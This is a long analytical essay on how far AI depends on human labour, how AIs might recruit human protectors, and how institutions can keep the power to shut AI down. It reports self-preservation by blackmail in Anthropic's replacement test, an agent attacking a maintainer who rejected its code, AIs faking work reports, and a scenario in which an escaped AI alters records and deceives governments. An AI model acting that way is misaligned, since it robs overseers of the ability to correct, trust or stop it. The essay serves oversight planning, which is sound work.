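Karnofsky describes a case in which AIs use a company's servers for their own purposes while every report shows them doing their assigned work. Staff who kept the servers running would be helping the AIs without knowing it. A false report is easier to catch when someone can compare it with records the AI can't change, such as electricity meter readings or a cloud provider's bill. If a company's AI reports that 1,000 chips are idle but their building is drawing full power, someone should investigate.

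### Threats

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would use blackmail to avoid being replaced. It put each of 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. The inbox contained messages showing that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

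The researchers had designed the story so that the model had few other ways to protect itself, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

Anthropic reported that its models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, never resorted to blackmail in this test. This is progress, but the test was famous by then, and the models may have recognised it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

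An AI agent has also put pressure on a real person. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used software library Matplotlib, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then published an article attacking his character and motives. Shambaugh did not give in and described the incident publicly. The agent's anonymous owner had shaped its combative personality, so the attack did not come from the model alone.

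Shambaugh's response points to the main weakness of threats, which is that the threatened person has a strong reason to report them, while paid or persuaded helpers may be happy with the arrangement. A report also gives officials the clear evidence of danger that they otherwise lack. A threat is most useful against someone who has something to hide and who alone can order the AI stopped. It is much less useful if a colleague can give the same order.

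### When a human faction shields an AI

A group of people may protect an AI because it helps them against other people. Suppose a governing party uses one to plan its campaigns and watch its opponents. If a regulator wants to shut down the AI, the party can replace the regulator. The regulator would be unable to stop the AI even if the AI had no goals of its own, like the tools discussed in the first section.

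If the AI does have goals of its own, each side may think it is using the other. *AI 2027* compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés had only a small force, but he allied with Tlaxcala and other rivals of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and most of the army that destroyed the city was Indigenous. His allies had their own quarrel with Tenochtitlan and didn't need to share his aims, but they later came under Spanish rule. The officials in the *AI 2027* scenario worry less about what an escaped AI could do alone than about what it could do with a foreign government.

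*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario written with help from the *AI 2027* team, describes such an alliance in more detail. The US government orders the shutdown of an AI called Agent-4 after tests suggest it is dangerous. But copies have already escaped, and Agent-4 offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It also promises that they can watch everything it does and switch it off whenever they like.

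More than a dozen governments accept Agent-4's help. Each can switch off only the copies on its own machines. A government that gave up Agent-4 on its own would lose that help while its neighbours kept theirs. The same problem discourages a country from stopping its own AI when a rival will not.

The United States responds with trade restrictions and a competing offer. It sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that let inspectors check their data centers for Agent-4, and gives them access to a more trustworthy model. Its closest allies and some other countries agree.

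The scenario's reasoning about governments' incentives is sound, though it is fiction and so not evidence of how they would behave. The countries most tempted to shelter Agent-4 are those with no good alternative, so a government that wants others to give up a dangerous AI will have more success if it can offer them an alternative.

### Why recruitment might fail

Everyone an AI approaches could report it, including the people who refuse. If each person who knows about the plan has the same independent chance of reporting it, the chance that it stays secret is:

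(1 − chance that one person reports it)^(number of people who know)

| People who know | Plan stays secret if each has a 1% chance of reporting it | Plan stays secret if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Almost 0% |

If one person in ten agrees to help, an AI that needs five helpers will have to approach about 50 people. Even if each person has only a 1% chance of reporting it, its chance of avoiding a report falls from 95% with five people to 61% with 50. It can improve its odds by choosing people who already oppose a shutdown.

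People who don't know they are working for an AI can't report it, although they may report something else that looks odd. A landlord who rents a warehouse to a real company, for example, has nothing to tell the police. Secrecy also matters much less to a lawful public movement like the one in the LessWrong post. Its members could openly say they wanted to protect the AI, and in a democracy they would be entitled to campaign for it.

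Reports also help only if somebody believes them. In *AI 2027*, people who distrust Agent-5 sound like conspiracy theorists because its work keeps turning out well. A regulator can make reports more useful by choosing investigators in advance and making sure they don't rely on the AI under suspicion.

A rival AI might expose the plan. In the Agent-4 scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and a competitor called Elara-3 test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and accuses Elara-3 in return, and the human experts can't be certain which to believe. The president orders Agent-4's shutdown without waiting for proof, because the experts think it is more likely than not to be dangerous.

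People may also be able to offer an AI a better deal than a conspiracy can. A government can pass a law that rewards informants, which courts can enforce, whereas an AI planning to break the law can't take its partners to court. But such an offer works only if the AI wants something people are willing to give. Rival AIs might also agree to keep each other's secrets, as copies of one model might.

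On present evidence, an AI is more likely to win over a few well-placed people than a whole population. In experiments, AI's effect on people's political views has been small or mostly short-lived, and a large secret plan would probably leak. A small group avoids both problems, particularly if its members already want the AI to keep running. An assessor should therefore look most closely at the five or ten people who could block a shutdown.

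### Telling recruited help from customer loyalty

Most people who defend an AI will do so because they find it useful. One way to identify them is to offer an equally good replacement and pay the cost of switching, which they should usually accept. Someone who refuses may be attached to the AI, have a private benefit to protect, or doubt that the replacement is as good. A refusal doesn't show whether the AI encouraged it, so an observer also needs to look at what the AI has been telling people.

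An evaluator can start by testing an AI's advice about its own future. For example, the evaluator could give the AI 200 cases in which a company must decide whether to keep a software supplier. The supplier is the AI's own developer in half of the cases, and the facts are otherwise the same. If the AI recommends keeping the supplier in 80% of the cases about its own developer and 50% of the others, it is favouring itself or its maker. The bias might come from commercial training rather than from any goal of the AI's, but either way the company should not ask the AI whether to replace it.

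The helper's behaviour offers further clues:

| What an observer sees | Consistent with ordinary loyalty | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| A customer opposes a shutdown | It can list the work it would lose | Its main evidence comes from the AI, and it hasn't checked any of it |
| An engineer delays a switch to another model | The delay is on record and ends when help arrives | The engineer hides the delay or changes the records |
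| Users campaign to keep a model | They organised the campaign themselves | The model urged them to contact officials |
| An official grants an exemption | The official gives reasons and an end date | The AI wrote the case for its own exemption |
| A contractor rents extra computers | The contractor can name the client and the purpose | Nobody can say who gave the instructions |

None of these signs proves that an AI has recruited anyone. People also hide delays to protect their jobs, and officials ask AI to draft many kinds of documents. The observer can act without knowing whether the AI has recruited someone, just as a court replaces a judge who owns shares in a company being sued, even if the judge has done nothing wrong. An official who depends on an AI for money, advice or companionship should not be the only person able to order its shutdown.

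## Measuring how far AI still depends on human work

An AI that needs millions of workers can't choose them carefully or keep them secret, as it could with five helpers, and those workers could make demands of their own. Mohseni's model represents the AI's degree of independence as a single number but doesn't include a way to measure it. An assessor has to look at the work itself, including who does it and how soon anyone would notice if they stopped.

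### What AI would need to survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described a *self-sufficient AI population* in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. This is a set of AI systems and their supporting machinery that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Robots would first have to keep such a population running by maintaining the power plants, the grid and the buildings that house the chips, and replacing whatever wore out. The AIs could then grow in number for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those efficiency gains ran out, they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto the wafers. They would also have to build new data centers, power plants to supply them, and more robots.

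Cotra's definition depends on both what AI systems can do and what they already run. If people still did all the maintenance at power plants, an AI that understood the work perfectly might be unable to build enough robots to do it before the grid failed. She expects AI to take over such work within a couple of years of becoming capable enough, because automated production would be faster and cheaper.

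In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path into stages by how much output an industry would lose if all its human workers disappeared. In every major industry today, she says, the loss would be 100%. She calls the point where it first drops below 100% "adequacy". At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

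Adequacy across the whole chain is roughly the point where Mohseni's independence first rises above 0 and stays there. In the earlier worked example, a deal could leave people better off than before AI until independence reached 0.8, so people's work could still be worth a lot to an AI that could survive without it. But people would lose their strongest threat, because a complete break with them would no longer destroy the AI.

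### How soon an AI would feel the loss of workers

A post by AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI with long-term goals would also destroy itself if it killed everyone today. To be sure it could survive without people, it would first have to practise running power grids and making chips. People would notice this practice more easily than lies about its aims. The AI could instead force or persuade the necessary workers to help, but they are spread across many companies and countries.

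The threat is weaker when the harm takes years to arrive. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. That is only a rough guide, since chips wear out at different rates and owners often replace working ones with better models. But it is enough to show how slowly a stoppage at the chip factories would reduce existing computing power. Suppose every chip lasts exactly six years:

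| Years after the supply of new chips stops | Chips left if the total had been constant | Chips left if the total had doubled every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 6 | None | None |

Rapid growth makes the chips younger on average, so an AI that has been expanding quickly can go longer without replacements. Engineers at a chip factory could stop its growth almost at once, which might make a company racing its rivals negotiate. But for several years they could do little to an AI whose only goal was to survive, and it could learn to do their jobs in that time.

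The people who run power plants and repair cooling systems have more immediate leverage, because chips without electricity or cooling stop working long before they wear out. Assessors should therefore measure the AI's independence over a particular period. A well-stocked data center might run for a week with nobody inside but would fail within a decade.

### Two forecasts of self-sufficiency

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the timing in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of one within twenty years is less than 10%. His median forecast is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

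Earlier research offers little help in choosing between them. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, listed 21 technologies AI would need, including self-repair and a supply of spare parts, and suggested that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century. That estimate came from asking chatbots to rate how difficult each technology would be.

Cotra and Lee are also forecasting from judgement, but they disagree about specific things that an assessor can check.

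### Whether robots lack brains or bodies

Factories already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, but Cotra and Lee agree that these are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them. If she is right, better AI could quickly make many existing robots useful. Lee puts more weight on the hardware, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it.

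Recent tests suggest that software was holding robots back considerably. The robotics company XDOF has AI models control a two-armed robot in 16 real tasks, with 30 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2%, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. The tasks were the same, so most of the improvement presumably came from the model.

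Robots may also need less of a sense of touch than Lee supposes. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the test's designer says he had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras.

Robots still have trouble using their hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google DeepMind's own results for Gemini Robotics 2, in which a robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Repairs usually involve both taking something apart and putting it back together.

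In November 2026 DeepMind announced a trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept up with the line.

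Those omissions matter because a person normally deals with the failures. If the 96% applied to each bracket, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would get about 20 wrong. A 25-step repair with a 96% chance of success at each step would succeed only 36% of the time, unless the robot could notice and correct its mistakes.

Another November test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), covered a wider range of work, but only in simulation. General-purpose AI models controlled a humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, then tried it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor delivered. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them got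 any laundry into a washing machine.

A simulation can't show how often a robot's motors fail or who would fix them. Neither November test included jobs such as replacing a transformer or repairing a machine in a chip factory, which an AI would need to master before it could do without people.

Robots are now improving so quickly that any such result will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks in which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground, whose business is evaluating robots, adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

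### Robots that last, and enough of them

Lee's case is stronger on durability. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. None of the tests above measured durability.

A population of robots can maintain itself only if:

robot work needed for each repair < robot work done between breakdowns

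The work on the left includes making the spare parts. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If each repair takes 20 hours of robot work, the robots spend a fifth of their time repairing one another. If it takes 120 hours, they can't keep up, and the number of working robots falls unless humans help. Unreliable robots could therefore support an AI if they were easy to repair, but they would have less time for other work.

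Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Cotra replies that once people agree a robot is good enough, they should forecast its numbers from production growth, as they do for solar panels.

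The answer then depends on how many robots an AI would need. If factories made 10,000 useful robots this year and doubled production annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. Even if none wore out, the total would not pass 100 million until the fourteenth year or a billion until the seventeenth. The millions of robots Cotra speaks of would fit her ten-year forecast if production of useful robots started now, but Lee's larger numbers would not.

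Two possibilities could undermine this calculation. Lee accepts that cheap robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs. Cotra thinks AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee expects such machines to take decades to develop.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

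Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads. For example, one engineer may know that a particular machine needs unusual settings to avoid a fault.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on these tasks because it is profitable, so the AI will have learned much of the knowledge before the experts leave. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error, even if it did the work badly at first.

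Cotra's first answer is persuasive for chip factories, where demand for AI chips already exceeds what manufacturers can supply. It is weaker for the thousands of small suppliers further back in the supply chain, whose owners may see little profit in automating a specialised job. Asterisk's Clara Collier raised this problem in the debate. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would eventually do those jobs too, so her forecast depends even more on robots becoming versatile.

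### When any worker will do

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes the work of tens of millions of people. She finds it plausible that, with millions of robots, the number could fall to a few thousand before reaching zero. Lee doubts this because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world. If AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that robots can't.

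Both expect an earlier milestone, when AI still needs human bodies but no longer needs human expertise. People with no special training would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would refuse to live that way, although some already run paid errands for AI agents.

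Experts would then lose their bargaining power long before people in general stopped being necessary. Suppose a plant needs 50 technicians and only 60 people nearby are qualified. If 11 of them refuse to work, the plant can't run normally. If AI can direct any of 10,000 local adults through the work, the plant still needs 50 workers, but 9,951 people would have to refuse before it was short of staff.

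The striking air traffic controllers of 1981 at least had the advantage that their replacements needed years of training. With good enough instructions from an AI, a newcomer might be useful in days. Counting only the people AI needs could therefore miss a large loss of leverage, and the time it takes to train a replacement is just as important to measure.

Cotra points out that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of workers, it might find enough people who are willing to help or whom it can force to help. It could then act against everyone else without being self-sufficient.

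### How dependence might limit the harm AI does

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) examines whether AI's need for people would lead it to treat them well, using a model that borrows from evolutionary biology. In the model, families of AI systems compete to multiply, and behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common. The AIs need not plan or care about anyone for this to happen.

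Each AI can spend some of its resources on helping people or use them all to multiply. Helping slows the growth of the AI's family in normal times. But occasionally a shared failure, such as a power crisis or a software fault, hits every member of a family at once, and the survivors are mostly those that people choose to repair. Helping people therefore improves a family's chance of surviving such a failure.

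If people repair only the AIs that helped them and offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that evolution favours is:

helpful share = p ÷ c − (1 − p) × h

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, c is the share of its resources that an AI gives up by helping, and h is the AIs' ability to repair themselves divided by people's ability to repair them. A negative result means no help, and the share can't exceed 100%.

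With a 2% chance of failure and a cost of 10%, an AI that can't repair itself at all helps people 20% of the time. That share falls to about 10% if its ability to repair itself reaches a tenth of people's, and to zero at a little over a fifth. In this example, people still do most of the recovery work when AI stops having any evolutionary reason to help them.

People also have to repair the right systems. With the same numbers and no self-repair, helpful behaviour disappears unless people target their repairs with more than about 86% accuracy. Rapid growth in the number of AIs is a further problem if people can repair only a fixed number of them, because each AI becomes less likely to be repaired and so gains less from pleasing the people who do the repairs.

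Lo and Zhao's most reassuring result is that, in their model, an AI that needs people to recover from failures can't drive the human population to zero. As human numbers fall, people can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI. The AI then does less harm, and the human population can recover. In one simulation, the human population fell, the AI population collapsed, people recovered and the AI grew again.

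This is a very low standard of safety, since a population can avoid extinction and still suffer terribly. The protection also ends if AI can keep growing without human repairs. People reached lasting growth within ten human generations in only 52% of 1,000 simulations of one such case. The simulations differed only in when the failures happened.

The model leaves out AIs that foresee their own dependence and plan around it. Lo and Zhao say its thresholds are not forecasts because nobody can yet estimate the inputs well. The model's practical use is to identify what to watch, such as self-repair, which could matter long before AI can mine quartz or make chips.

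### What to track

Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that produces and runs AI, recording what people and robots each do, and then to follow how the number of necessary people changes. She admits that she doesn't know today's figure. An assessor could begin with three indicators for each stage, from mines to data centers:

| Indicator | How to calculate it | Sign of growing independence | How it can mislead |
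|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per unit of computing | Hours people work ÷ computing power they support | It falls at every stage | It also falls when chips get faster |
| Spare-parts stocks | Parts in store ÷ parts used each month | The scarcest parts last longer | Owners also stock up against ordinary shortages |
| Repairs without people | Repairs that robots finish alone ÷ all repairs | It rises for difficult repairs | Many easy repairs can hide a few that only people can do |

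Suppose people work 100,000 hours a year at a data center with 50,000 chips, or two hours per chip. The owner expands to 300,000 chips that are each twice as fast, and staff hours rise to 150,000. Human hours per unit of computing have fallen by seven-eighths, although robots haven't taken over any tasks. An assessor should therefore also record total hours, which show how much work an AI would have to replace. The assessor should also record how long it takes to train a newcomer with an AI's help.

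The essential spare part that would run out first matters more than the average supply. A site with three years' supply of pumps and two months' supply of filters may need outside help in two months. If an owner suddenly stores several years' worth of every part, the assessor should ask who decided to do that and why. A war or a trade dispute would be an ordinary explanation, but the larger stock would still make the AI less dependent on suppliers.

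"Automated repair" needs a strict definition, because a company could say that a robot fixed a pump when a person found the fault, brought the part and tested the result. Lee expects automation to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people. If that held for repairs at a site with 1,000 a year, 10 to 50 would still need a person, and leaving any one of them undone might stop the machines. The assessor should read the records of those repairs first, and check each year which of them robots can now do.

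## Keeping the power to switch AI off usable

As AI comes to depend less on people, institutions may also lose the ability to work without it. Staff forget how to do a job, and their old software stops working with newer records. An institution can prevent this by taking seven steps in order.

| Step | Main cost | Main choice | How it fails | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List critical uses | Staff time | Whether users or outsiders draw up the list | It misses AI inside bought software | An outage stops something that isn't on the list |
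| Keep a fallback for each | A second contract, or staff who stay in practice | Another AI, ordinary software or people | It is too small or depends on the same supplier | It has never handled a full day's work |
| Rehearse withdrawal | Errors and delays during drills | Live systems or a simulation | Managers pick quiet hours and easy cases | Every drill succeeds |
| Prepare partial steps | Engineering work in advance | How finely to separate tasks and users | The controls exist only on paper | A narrow order causes a full shutdown |
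| Name who decides, and on what evidence | Some false alarms | How many people must agree | Everyone waits for certainty | Staff on duty can't say who is in charge |
| Protect those people | Legal cover and secure jobs | How hard they should be to dismiss | Their careers depend on keeping the AI on | People who raise concerns lose their posts |
| Fix terms early | A higher price or a later start | Which terms to insist on | The customer waits until it can't leave | The supplier refuses terms it once offered |

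### Critical uses and their fallbacks

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, advise sorting AI uses by what is at stake and checking whether a failure could spread to other systems. A hospital might manage for a month without AI summaries of meetings but for only two hours without the AI that orders blood. It might also find that its staff rota runs on the same model, through software from another company. A list of these uses should give the longest interruption each can tolerate, because a fallback that takes two days to start won't help with the blood orders.

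Oil-importing countries have long paid for a fallback they hope not to need. After the 1973 oil embargo, a group of them founded the International Energy Agency, which requires its importing members to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. By the end of 2022, members had released stocks together five times. The US Treasury estimated that the 2022 releases cut American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, when the price had peaked at about $5. The Treasury was judging its own government's policy, but even if its higher figure is right, the releases eased the shortage without ending it.

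A reserve is much less useful if the supplier controls it. Germany's largest gas store, at Rehden, belonged to a subsidiary of the Russian state company Gazprom and was almost empty when Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany then passed a law requiring operators to fill their stores before winter. An AI customer takes a similar risk if its only fallback is an older model from the same company.

An institution can't stockpile AI's work, but it can keep a downloaded model, spare computers and people who know the job. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that extra copies of a dangerous system are a poor fallback because they keep the service running but also make the system harder to stop.

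### Drills on live systems

Netflix deliberately causes failures in its own systems to practice handling them. After it began moving to Amazon's cloud, its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when staff are there to fix any problems. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of its machines to repair a security flaw. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 of those did not come back, but its customers had no interruption.

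Drills prepare people only for the kinds of failure they rehearse. On Christmas Eve 2012, a fault in the Amazon service that spread traffic among servers left many Netflix customers unable to stream films for hours. Netflix had practised losing single servers, which prepared it for losing more servers but not for a fault in the service that directed traffic to them. It later practised moving all its traffic out of a region.

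An institution could first withdraw an AI from one office for an hour, then from a region for a day, and eventually do so without warning staff. It should record how much work piles up and how many mistakes people make. Where a mistake could kill someone, as in ambulance dispatch, staff should first run the fallback alongside the AI and compare the results. A simulation is safer than a live drill, but it will probably miss software that nobody knew depended on the AI.

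### How bank resolution plans worked in 2023

Bank regulators have planned for the failure of large banks, which is closer to the loss of an indispensable AI company. After the rescues of 2008, they required large banks to write resolution plans, which explain how the authorities could sell or close a failing bank without harming the wider economy. Three large American banks and Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, failed between March and May 2023.

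The American plans were of limited use. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes over failed banks, had expected about three months for final preparations, after a longer period of close monitoring. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) reports that it had one day for Silicon Valley Bank, two for Signature and four for First Republic. Signature's first plan was not yet due. Silicon Valley Bank's plan did not list possible buyers, and the FDIC division that handles failed banks first got access to it the day before the bank failed. Some staff were unsure who held a key leadership role.

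Tools that the FDIC had prepared for any large bank worked better. Standard legal documents helped it set up temporary "bridge" banks quickly, and special pay packages persuaded thousands of employees to stay. It sold most of Signature after eight days and Silicon Valley Bank after sixteen. It sold First Republic on the day that bank closed. A regulator planning for the loss of an AI company should likewise prepare contracts in advance, along with pay packages for the engineers needed to keep essential services running.

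Swiss officials had much more warning. They began intensive planning for Credit Suisse in the summer of 2022, and by 19 March 2023 they were ready to carry out a resolution that would have wiped out its shareholders. They chose instead to support a takeover by UBS, with a government guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concludes that the resolution plan was a workable alternative, though the Board had a reason to defend such plans because it wrote the international standards behind them.

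The plan may still have affected the bargain, even though officials never used it. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, whereas a resolution would have left them with nothing. The Swiss regulator said it would have gone ahead with the resolution if the merger talks had failed. Preparing the plan therefore gave the government a better fallback in the negotiations.

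Nobody has yet used such a plan on one of the largest American banks, as the FDIC's chairman acknowledged in American Banker's *We have a strategy to fail a 'too big to fail' bank*. Planning can also become paperwork, and some plans run to tens of thousands of pages, according to the American Banker opinion piece *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork*. In October 2025 the FDIC's acting chair, Travis Hill, said that the best outcome was usually a sale over a weekend. The agency had stopped requiring banks to build their plans around a bridge bank, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). A plan for losing an AI should similarly be short enough for staff to use on the day they learn of the problem.

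### Partial steps and the people who decide

Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI no more permissions than its task requires. Separate permissions also make it easier to block one task without shutting the whole AI down. If an AI has one permission to answer customers and another to pay refunds, a manager can stop the refunds while the AI keeps answering customers.

The institution should write down beforehand what evidence would justify each step. Mohseni advises against relying only on how capable an AI appears in tests, since it may hide its abilities. Other triggers could include altered records, unexplained use of computers or a failed drill.

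The number of people who must agree to a shutdown affects both the chance of missing a justified one and the chance of ordering an unjustified one. Suppose three officials decide independently, and each would order a justified shutdown 90% of the time and an unjustified one 5% of the time.

| Who must agree | Chance that a justified shutdown goes ahead | Chance that an unjustified shutdown goes ahead |
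|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 14% |
| Any two | 97% | 0.7% |
| All three | 73% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three officials to agree prevents most wrongful shutdowns and rarely blocks a justified one. In an emergency, one official could order a pause that ends after 72 hours unless a second agrees to extend it. But if one minister can dismiss all three, they aren't independent and the percentages no longer apply.

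These officials need legal protection, secure terms of office and no financial interest in the AI. Each also needs a deputy, so that nobody can block a decision by putting pressure on one person. But job security also protects officials who are bad at the job, so a good compromise is a fixed term, with dismissal only for reasons that the law sets out.

People who report problems also need protection. Barnett and colleagues include protected channels for whistleblowers among the measures that face no technical obstacle. If an engineer can report a danger only through a manager whose bonus depends on the AI, the officials may never hear about it.

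### Mohseni's case for early commitments

A customer has the most bargaining power before it depends on a supplier. Useful terms include notice before a withdrawal, continued access to an older version, records that rivals' software can read, and help with drills. The customer may have to pay more or start later to get them.

Even a very large customer can lose bargaining power by waiting. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two biggest customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, but no customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The five biggest together still provided about 25%, so they could probably get a good deal by bargaining jointly. A small firm can't get such a deal alone and may need a regulator to set minimum terms for everyone.

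Mohseni applies similar reasoning to people and AI as a whole. The wasteful halts in his model also disappear if the AI can bind itself in advance to give people a particular share.

The commitment has to come early because its terms reflect each side's power when they agree to it. It also has to hold later, when the AI may be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Nobody has yet built a device that could reliably bind an AI much more capable than people, so regulators can't require one today, and it remains a goal for research. In the meantime, ordinary contracts can bind the companies that own AI.

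Mohseni also advises people to track how much AI still depends on them for labour, chips and power, as well as what it can do, and to preserve their ability to penalize it. He recommends penalties large enough to stop selfish AIs from spreading, and monitors from outside the population they watch. Anyone who proposes tighter control of computing should also say who would benefit.

This advice depends on his assumption that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. If that is wrong, people will have spent money on tracking and drills they needed less than expected. If it is right, leverage gives people only a limited time to learn to align AI and check that they have succeeded.

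### What preparation is worth to a payments company

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a company handles $52 billion of payments a year, or $2 billion every two weeks. One AI does 70% of its fraud checks, covering $1.4 billion of payments every two weeks. The company earns a 2% fee on each payment.

If the AI becomes unavailable without warning, the company has to use rules that nobody has updated. Extra fraud costs it 0.5% of the $1.4 billion in payments, or $7 million. The rules also wrongly reject 10% of those payments, which costs it $2.8 million in fees. Emergency staff and engineers cost another $2.2 million.

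Quarterly drills would keep the rules more workable and the staff better prepared. A second AI supplier would handle most tasks almost as well as the first.

| Cost ($ million) | Unprepared | Drills only | Drills and second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fraud | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Lost fees | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Emergency work | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| **Total for a two-week withdrawal** | **12.0** | **9.0** | **2.0** |
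| **Preparation, per year** | **0** | **0.2** | **1.0** |

Preparation pays when:

yearly chance of withdrawal > yearly cost of preparation ÷ loss it prevents

Drills and a second supplier together cost $1 million a year and would prevent a $10 million loss in a withdrawal, so they are worthwhile if the chance of a withdrawal is above 10% a year. But the company should also consider the two measures separately. Drills alone cost $0.2 million a year and would prevent $3 million of losses, so they are worthwhile above 6.7%. Adding the second supplier costs another $0.8 million a year and would prevent another $7 million of losses, so it is worthwhile only above 11.4%. If the chance is 9%, the company should run drills but do without the second supplier.

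Two weeks is a realistic length for an outage, since Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The yearly chance of an outage is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's older models stayed online during that withdrawal, so the payments company should estimate the chance of losing every suitable model from its supplier, which is lower than the chance of losing the newest one.

The calculation also leaves out losses to other people. If preparation would save shops and shoppers another $10 million in each withdrawal, it is worthwhile for society when the chance of a withdrawal is above 5% a year, but the company would not choose it until the chance reached 10%. Between those two levels, a regulator would have a good reason to require it.

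Preparation also immediately improves the company's bargaining position. An unprepared company could lose $12 million if its supplier cut it off, so it might accept a large price rise to avoid that. With a second supplier, it would lose only $2 million.

### Higher costs, careless competitors and shared faults

Fallbacks raise costs, and requiring them for every use would slow the adoption of useful AI. Delay can cause harm, for example if a hospital puts off using an AI that finds cancers earlier. Institutions can limit the burden by requiring fallbacks only for critical uses. They can also set up fallbacks while the old system still works and staff remember how to use it, since keeping a skill is usually cheaper than rebuilding it.

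Competitors might skip these costs and charge less. Many firms, however, already pay for part of the preparation. The share of enterprises that run three or more families of AI models has risen from 68% to 81% (Messer, 2026, *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*). A firm may still be unprepared to switch if it uses one model for programming and another for customer service but has never tested whether either could do the other's job. A rule that requires these tests of every firm in an industry removes the advantage of skipping them, except for competitors abroad.

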